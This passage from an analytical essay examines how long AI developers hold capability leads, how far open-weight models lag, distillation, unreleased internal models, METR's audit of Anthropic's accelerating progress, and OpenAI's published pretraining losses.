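| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |

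OpenAI led for 1,014 of these 1,183 days (86%), and three of its later spells lasted about six or seven months. The seven-week median mostly reflects how often companies release models, since any 17 leaders that share 28 months must average about seven weeks each in the lead. If two equally good companies each released a better model every fourteen weeks, with their releases evenly staggered, the lead would also change every seven weeks.

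Some of the leads were too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while the 90% interval for GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide. Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant rises. The end of OpenAI's last period in the lead is also uncertain. In its analysis of GPT-4's record, Epoch named GPT-5.5 Pro as the leader when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already out, but its later list has Fable 5 ahead by 0.8 points.

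Two of OpenAI's leads were much larger. In December 2024, o1 scored 7.5 points more than the best model from any other company. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this lead equaled about six months of progress, but Google overtook o1 in 98 days. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic's best scored model, or about five months of progress, and Anthropic caught up with Fable 5 in 47 days. Anthropic could hardly have studied GPT-5.5 Pro, worked out its methods and trained a new model in that time, so it must already have been well into developing Fable 5 when OpenAI took the lead.

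### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models show how long catching up takes for developers that mostly have less compute than the leaders. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. An earlier Epoch analysis found a lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

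This test is generous to open models. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would have been six months. That is probably closer to what most people mean by being behind, since the average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

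The lag also changes in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026, higher than any model released before 5 March, which put it about four and a half months behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, was seven months behind by the same measure.

More recent estimates vary by subject. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Open models seem further behind in cybersecurity. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on longer ones, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured six to ten months for earlier open models. In an October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are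 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. Epoch AI compared both open and closed models and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reports that the current lag could grow to nine months because the United States has tightened its rules on renting out chips and closed developers have made distillation harder. At the time, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. An 18-point gap is compatible with a lag of only three months if the leading model has just improved sharply.

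None of these lags measures how long methods take to spread between developers. A developer with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of its compute would still be behind, and one that trained on the leader's outputs could be close behind without knowing the leader's methods.

### Staff, lawsuits and shared ideas

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether the usual ways of catching up help developers with little compute more than those with a lot. If a method helps both equally, a developer with a tenth of the compute remains just as far behind. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

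Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move both to and from frontier developers. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, while many more have left universities for companies with large amounts of computing power. Frontier developers also tend to pay more. Epoch estimates that a junior research scientist earns roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. These moves show that methods can spread through hiring, but not how many have.

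xAI has argued in court that its secrets left with its staff. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, who it alleged had copied confidential files before he was due to join OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI itself, which denied the claims. A federal judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. The lawsuits are good evidence that xAI worried about losing secrets this way. They are poor evidence about leads, since even a proven theft would not show how much compute the stolen method saved or whether OpenAI already had something as good.

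Published papers don't give developers with little compute much of an advantage either. A small developer can read what Google publishes, but frontier developers also read the academic literature and can inspect open models in detail. They are also better placed to use methods that work better with more compute.

Rivals may also reach the same result independently. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing models. They appeared too close together for either company to have copied the other's finished model. The quick replies to o1 followed the same pattern. This doesn't prove that the companies independently found the same method, since both could have trained unusually large models that spring with quite different methods, or ideas could have passed between them long before either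 model was ready.

Training time is another reason to think followers start early. Epoch points out that a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run. If open-weight models are four to six months behind, that leaves only one to three months to work out what the leader did and test it. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy working recipes.

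### Distillation

Distillation helps the compute-poor more clearly than the other channels, because the leader has already paid for the stronger model. Epoch cites experiments in which DeepSeek's R1 taught much smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen model:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
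| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability, even though R1's advantage in total parameters was far greater than the active parameter counts suggest. The amount of pretraining compute saved depended heavily on the test. Compared with models trained in the ordinary way, the students needed several times less for their GPQA scores and orders of magnitude less for their scores on a standard mathematics test. Epoch tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation reduces compute several-fold but less than tenfold.

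A saving of that size would explain much of how open developers keep up. If everyone's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be a year behind. Distillation that made its training 3.2 times more efficient would cut that lag to six months, close to the stricter estimate for open models.

Most of the evidence that companies distilled competitors' models comes from the companies whose models were allegedly used. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. According to Epoch, MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would have been ample, since about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. How much this text improved MiniMax's models is unknown. A student model also usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well on many kinds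 of task, and distilled models can do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use.

In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies. It also hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese news article from @IT. Closed developers usually call distillation a breach of their terms of service, not copyright infringement, because it is unclear how copyright law applies to models. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress came from distillation. The timing of the accusations may show only that K3's scores alarmed Washington, which would have been just as alarmed if the model had caught up by other means.

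Epoch concludes that a company probably can't make up for having ten times less compute, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning training might change that. It admits its evidence is limited. The conclusion is about compute-poor developers, so it helps little in estimating how quickly Google or Anthropic could copy OpenAI. Those companies can run the same experiments and train at similar scale, so they need distillation less.

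### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons date a model from its release, which its developer can delay. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. If Anthropic's first comparable model was Claude 3 Opus, and Anthropic released it soon after training, OpenAI's real lead over Anthropic was longer than 352 days. But Anthropic may also have delayed releasing a comparable model.

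Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer case. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, partners in the Project Glasswing programme were already using it to find and fix bugs, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic limited access to selected partners, and Axios suggested that stronger models could be handled the same way. Epoch's data on GPT-4's record includes an early version of Mythos Preview but no ECI score for it. OpenAI's apparent lead of 5.8 points that month therefore excludes a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's recovery in 47 days is less surprising if it had a strong unreleased model all along.

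Outsiders saw some effects of the restricted model. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Epoch thinks AI was probably finding them at scale, though it can't attribute every one to Mythos. Outsiders may therefore be able to detect a hidden model from the work people do with it, even when no one can put it on a leaderboard.

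OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August, four weeks before the release began. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. Meanwhile, Anthropic was heavily using a stronger model internally that it had no plans to release.

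By November the gap between internal and public models had apparently become large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Mills also points to public results from unreleased models, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of a research version of Claude.

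Mills's sources gave no benchmark scores or training compute, so "far more powerful" can't be converted into months or a compute multiplier. Many of them were also worried about safety, which may have led them to emphasise the models' power. But two dozen sources are more credible than a single unhappy employee, and in the statement Mills quotes, Anthropic's spokesperson did not dispute that stronger internal models exist, saying instead that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

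Suppose the best internal models are six months ahead of the best public ones. At 14 points a year, that adds 7 points to the 8-point gap between open and closed models, for a true gap of 15 points, or about thirteen months of progress. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped releasing models, open models would appear to catch up within about half a year, even though the real gap might be growing. Followers could also no longer distil the newest models, and would see fewer demonstrations of what is possible.

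Because both companies reportedly have such models, this would mainly be a lead over everyone else. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead depends on how long each holds its models back. If both wait six months, comparing their public models gives roughly the right answer. If one waits three months and the other nine, the one that waits nine is six months ahead when their public models look equal.

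### What near-equal scores can hide

Two companies can also release similarly good models and still have very different methods. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the ECI and an open model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series scored 145.8. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute to train (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Qwen3 model).

Alibaba's methods were not necessarily 100 times better. Epoch calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and Alibaba could have used other models' outputs or tuned its model more closely to benchmarks. Grok 4 was probably also inefficient for its size. But if even a tenfold difference remained after accounting for these factors, it would be a large lead in methods that the scores alone would not reveal.

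Selling prices are an equally poor guide. @IT reports that Kimi K3 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index at about half the cost to the user. Moonshot might have a more efficient model or accept a smaller profit. Even if its model is cheaper to run, it could have cost more to train.

Scores also bunch together near the top of a benchmark. In the equation behind the ECI, with a slope of 1, a model whose capability is three units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 95.3%, and a model four units above should score 98.2%. On a 100-question test, the difference is about three answers, which a few mistakes in the answer key could hide.

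Harder benchmarks help the ECI with this problem, but the index is still imprecise at the frontier. GPT-5.5 Pro's 90% interval is about six points wide, equivalent to five months of progress. Models can also have different strengths that a single score doesn't show. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering, according to *Jaeho Lee*, Epoch AI's page listing the researcher's work. A lead in software engineering might matter more than the overall score to a company that uses its models to develop the next ones.

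A developer can also lead in methods without leading in models. If two models perform equally well but one developer used a quarter of the other's training compute, its methods and data are four times as efficient. OpenAI's long spells at the top need not have come from better methods, because it also spent more on compute than Anthropic in 2025. A rival with better methods but fewer chips might look level with OpenAI, or slightly behind, until it gets more chips.

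## An outside audit of one developer

An evaluator with access to a company's internal records can test for a hidden lead more directly, because it can see the unreleased models and how much compute went into them. METR had this kind of access at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its assessment on 5 November and called the access unprecedented.

### The evidence METR received

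The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its internal models, training compute figures for many areas of its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR also saw how much code the staff produced, how much the company spent on running AI agents, and which employees the company credited with particular advances. METR interviewed about 15 key staff.

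METR also received Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders' central estimates of the yearly gain run from under 3x to about 60x. Anthropic's data could show which estimate is closest, at least for one company, but the public version of the assessment relies mainly on benchmark scores.

In a few cases Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR, and some topics were excluded from the interviews for the same reason. METR may therefore never have seen some of the company's most valuable methods. It also depended on Anthropic's staff, two of whom spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for the project. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access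 to their models for evaluations.

### A doubling in pace

METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, known as the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on how the index works, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. To look for acceleration, one fits two connected straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes:

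acceleration = points per year after the break / points per year before it

METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9x for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. To explain the method, Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, uses the example of the index previously rising 15 points a year. It would now be rising 28.5 points a year, with an interval of 22.5 to 42. Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the latest year as in the two years before it.

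METR's overall conclusion is vaguer than that and draws on more evidence. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. That range is a judgement rather than a confidence interval. The team disagreed about how to read the evidence, but most members accepted the conclusion. Thomas notes that the index estimate also falls outside its confidence interval when METR uses different methods.

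The baseline could be too low. METR had reasons to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, and if the company's normal rate was 20% higher than measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9x to about 1.6x. OpenAI had the top ECI score for most of that period, so Anthropic may also have sped up partly by catching up, using methods that OpenAI already had. That part of the acceleration would not come from methods new to the field.

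The index also favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade. These tasks suit reinforcement learning best, so models may be improving on them much faster than on messy work such as deciding which research project to drop. But METR lists reasons why the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

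### Faster progress without faster compute growth

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still have contributed a large part of Anthropic's progress, as long as that part was no larger than before. In the equation that Ho and colleagues used, C = k × ln(F) + b, capability rises with training compute F and with the quality of methods and data, b, so:

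yearly gain in C = k × (yearly gain in ln F) + (yearly gain in b)

If the compute term stays the same while the total grows 1.9x, the whole increase has to come from b. Methods and data must then have accelerated by more than 1.9x, and by how much depends on the share of the earlier progress that came from compute. In this table the earlier yearly gain is set at 1:

| Share of earlier gain from compute | Gain from methods and data, before | Gain from methods and data, after | Acceleration in methods and data |
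|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.67 | 1.57 | 2.4x |
| Half | 0.50 | 1.40 | 2.8x |
| Two thirds | 0.33 | 1.23 | 3.7x |

These accelerations are in logarithmic growth, so they imply large changes in compute multipliers. Suppose Anthropic's methods and data used to improve 4x a year, Amodei's guess for the industry, and these improvements accounted for half of its progress. At 2.8 times that logarithmic growth rate, they would now be improving 4^2.8, or nearly 50x, a year.

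A figure that large is a good reason to distrust the simple equation. The slope k may have changed, for instance because Anthropic moved compute from pretraining to reasoning training, where the same amount raised scores more. That would still count as algorithmic progress, but it would be a one-off gain. Newer models may also use more compute while working on a task, and training compute doesn't include that.

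The result also doesn't separate algorithms from data, because b includes both. An optimiser and a collection of simulated programming tasks would raise the index equally if each halved the compute needed for a given score, but rivals could copy the optimiser much more easily. METR saw figures on data efficiency and on progress in reinforcement learning, so it may know roughly how the gains divide between algorithms and data, but its readers can't tell.

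### How much AI assistance contributed

Before the assessment, METR thought a large acceleration was unlikely without a remarkable increase in some input other than compute. It now thinks that input was mostly AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though METR called this estimate very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

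AI assistance reduces the compute needed to train a model only indirectly, by helping researchers find better algorithms and produce better data sooner. An estimate that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the gain is therefore compatible with all of the gain coming from private methods and data.

On the simplest reading of the estimate, AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9x, so without AI Anthropic would have been improving at about 1.18 times its old rate. AI would then be making the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9/1.18). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's central figures don't contradict this, because the near doubling they show is relative to Anthropic's past rate, not to the rate it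 would have now without AI.

Anthropic's staff described much larger effects in informal Slack polls, where users of its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

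Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned a smaller claim, that an earlier Mythos model gave a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim meant that the model helped Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay called such a gain very unlikely.

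Some of the staff may still have been right about their own tasks. Suppose half the time on a research project goes to writing code and the other half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of its former time, which makes it about 1.8 times faster.

METR heard that AI was mainly assisting researchers and not yet making many fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. Even assistance could affect leads between developers. In the toy model of discovery, a developer that found improvements 50% more often than its rival pulled further ahead every year. If the 80% estimate is about right, AI has raised Anthropic's rate of discovery by at least 50%, and other companies can't use the best of the models that Anthropic's researchers use.

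### What outsiders had missed

Outsiders could judge Anthropic's progress only from its released models and its own statements. Mowshowitz, who had expected an acceleration, accepts that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate.

Three unreleased models trained after Mythos continued the fast trend, which makes it hard to argue that Mythos was a single lucky jump. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, code names that Anthropic supplied in place of its internal ones. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7x. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9x is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared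 with the confidence interval.

A growing delay before release can hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's best internal model used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 28.5. At the start of the year the company releases each model as soon as it is ready, but by the end it waits six months. Its released models then gain only half of 28.5 points that year, or about 14, so outsiders see progress slow slightly. Nobody outside Anthropic knows its average delay, but Model 2 had been ready for about three months when METR finished its work.

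Outsiders had other hints, such as revenue. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth rate had changed. Such totals could easily mislead an outsider looking for acceleration inside one developer.

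METR's data included an unreleased model from 2022. An early model can also change the estimate, because it helps set the slope of the first line. If it was better than the later trend suggests, the old rate of progress looks slower and the recent acceleration larger. It also shows that, four years before METR's visit, Anthropic already had a model outsiders could not test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, names Model 2 alongside Mythos 5 and has a section on unreleased models. METR compared the public version with a private one and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had not finished Model 4 when the report appeared, but METR's complaint was about acceleration already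 under way.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In a May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Someone who had read everything Anthropic published about its rate of progress could therefore still have underestimated it.

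### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. To a large extent, the conclusions did. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their content. Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data METR had received, leaving only a summary.

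Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing "exactly what is driving the speedup" would expose commercially sensitive information and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

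McCandlish's reasons are evidence that Anthropic believes it knows something useful that at least some rivals don't, since a roadmap would not help a company that had already made the same advances. The redactions also weakened the public case for findings that Anthropic largely accepts.

This is evidence only of what Anthropic believes. Anthropic can't see OpenAI's or Google's private methods any better than they can see its own, so it would sensibly redact a method even if it thought there was only a small chance that they lacked it. The roadmap might also describe how Anthropic organises its AI agents rather than how it trains models. And Anthropic was about to sell shares that month, so it had a commercial reason to protect even a 1.2x gain and may not have minded if investors imagined a larger one.

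The public version may still help rivals by showing that a developer can roughly double its pace of progress with about the same growth in compute as before, and that AI assistance probably accounts for most of the speedup. OpenAI's release of o1 gave DeepSeek similar encouragement, though o1 was a working model that anyone could try, while METR's readers have only an estimate.

Critics objected mainly to how little the public could check. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa complained that the public had received METR's verdict without the evidence. METR concedes most of this, writing that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. Fewer redactions might not have settled the matter, because METR's and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

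Mowshowitz also wanted fewer redactions, but he thought the report was worth having even with them. He suggested that Congress ask for the full version, by subpoena if necessary. His interpretation was more alarming than METR's. He wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence that a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it had little confidence in that assessment. One year of faster growth, with an interval from 1.5x to 2.8x, is also a weak basis for forecasting the next.

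McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish an analysis of its own speed of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy. The analysis would be most useful here if it gave separate efficiency figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, though those figures are also the most likely to help a competitor.

METR studied only Anthropic, so it measured Anthropic's private progress but not its lead over other developers. Anthropic's doubled pace would have gained it about a year's worth of progress on OpenAI in twelve months if OpenAI had continued at the old pace, but nothing if OpenAI had doubled its pace too, however far both had moved ahead of public methods. OpenAI reports strong progress towards an automated AI researcher, so it is doubtful that Anthropic gained the full year.

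## A developer's own training losses

On 22 November 2026, seventeen days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models (models that have finished pretraining but not the later stages) from GPT-3.5 onwards. Anthropic has not published figures of this kind. Frontier developers typically guard them as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. They don't show competitors how to match its results. They are the closest thing to a public record of whether one developer's pretraining improves steadily or in jumps.

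### What the number measures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity uses only the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. One takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability and averages it over the whole text. Suppose a model reads the line of code "return total / count" and gives these probabilities:

| Actual next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
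|---|---|---|
| return | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| total | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| / | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| count | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The average loss is 0.83, which gives a perplexity of e^0.83, or about 2.3. This means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens. Most of the loss comes from the last token. A model that gave "count" a probability of 0.2, and the other tokens the same probabilities, would have an average loss of 0.66.

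### Thirteen base models

OpenAI tested every model on the same snapshot of its own code, which it had held out of the training data. Pachocki's essay gives only a few of the losses in its text and shows the rest on a plot. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes where several of the other models fall, and Microsoft supplied a comparison for one more:

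| Base model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Lower than GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Close to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Near 0.82 |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems (2026) | About 0.76 |
| Newest internal model | Lower than GPT-6.2 |

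In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses plotted against release date. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit.

The first line makes the early years look steadier than they were. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Losses then barely changed for almost three years, except for GPT-4.5, a much larger model. The fall in 2026 was spread over several models, so a single discovery seems less likely to have caused it, although scaling up one new method in stages could produce the same pattern.

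GPT-4.5 also makes the break harder to date. With that model, OpenAI had already reached roughly GPT-5.5's loss in February 2025, so the first part of the 2026 fall only brought the loss back to that earlier level. OpenAI's best loss barely changed for fourteen months, then fell quickly.

### Scores rose while the losses stood still

OpenAI's models improved a lot during the flat years. Epoch AI found large gains on the benchmarks of the time, both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index also kept rising, and OpenAI led it for most of those years.

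Reasoning training explains much of the difference. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, GPT-4o was the base for o1, o3 and o4-mini, so OpenAI could release much stronger models without a matching fall in pretraining loss.

So one developer's progress can look smooth on a capability index even when its components improve unevenly. OpenAI gained mainly from reasoning training while its pretraining losses were flat, and then its pretraining progress sped up. Someone who saw only the index would have had little reason to suspect the change. Looking only at losses can mislead too, because a lower loss doesn't necessarily put a company's products ahead. Willison (2026) noted on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring slightly below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. Anthropic may have made similar progress in pretraining,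 or it may be better at the later stages of training.

### Why a flat line can hide better methods

A base model's loss depends on its size, its data, its training compute and its developer's methods. OpenAI published the losses but not the training compute, which did not always rise from one model to the next. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the newsletter Transformer, earlier GPT releases were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

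On the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would occupy at least 200,000 chips for about three months, out of the roughly 500,000 OpenAI had at the start of 2025. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and researchers had found ways to improve models that took less compute than additional pretraining.

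Suppose that OpenAI's pretraining methods improved 3x a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. By the end, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4's loss with about a twentieth of the compute (3^2.75 ≈ 20). If it used this saving to train smaller, cheaper-to-run models, the plot would be flat despite almost three years of rapid algorithmic progress. The plot would look the same if OpenAI had kept its compute constant and its methods hadn't improved.

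Even a large fall in loss can't be converted into a compute multiplier without knowing the floor, the loss that no model can remove. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is for its own code. Suppose the loss above the floor E shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is effective compute and the exponent is an assumption. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 then requires effective compute to grow by this factor:

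((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.15)

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute | Left for methods and data if training compute grew 10x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7x | 0.7x |
| 0.5 | 21x | 2.1x |
| 0.6 | 82x | 8.2x |

The same two losses are therefore compatible with methods that got worse, roughly doubled in efficiency, or improved eightfold. On this formula, effective compute accelerated by more than METR's sevenfold figure, because each further drop of 0.01 in loss takes more effective compute as the loss approaches the floor. How much more also depends on the floor, and the plot can't separate the effect of methods from that of new chips.

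### Two years of stored research

Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. METR attributed much more of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, though it was measuring benchmark progress. Pachocki doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute, which would be necessary to find a hidden lead in methods.

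gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, fills in some of the history. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. For the two years before that, gw writes, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. Press reports from the time broadly agree. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cited a report in December 2024 that Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

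gw suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used compute it had previously been unable to use well. A few overlapping training runs could then have produced the whole fall. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be shown to be better than this one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, OpenAI's methods may have improved far more steadily than its losses did. A company that finds twelve separate gains of 1.2x over two years and first uses them together in one large run will appear to have made a single gain of 8.9x. Its rivals still face a sudden jump, and they couldn't have seen the lead build up, because a method that works in experiments doesn't lower any published loss until a large model uses it.

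Some hints appeared before the losses came out. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Developing ‘Garlic’ Model to Counter Google’s Recent Gains* that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told colleagues about a new model that was doing well in internal tests. The Decoder reported that at the release of GPT-5.5, Pachocki called recent AI progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". Companies often talk this way about their next products, so outsiders had good reason to discount his remarks, but Pachocki had probably already seen some of the results.

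### Doubts about the measurement

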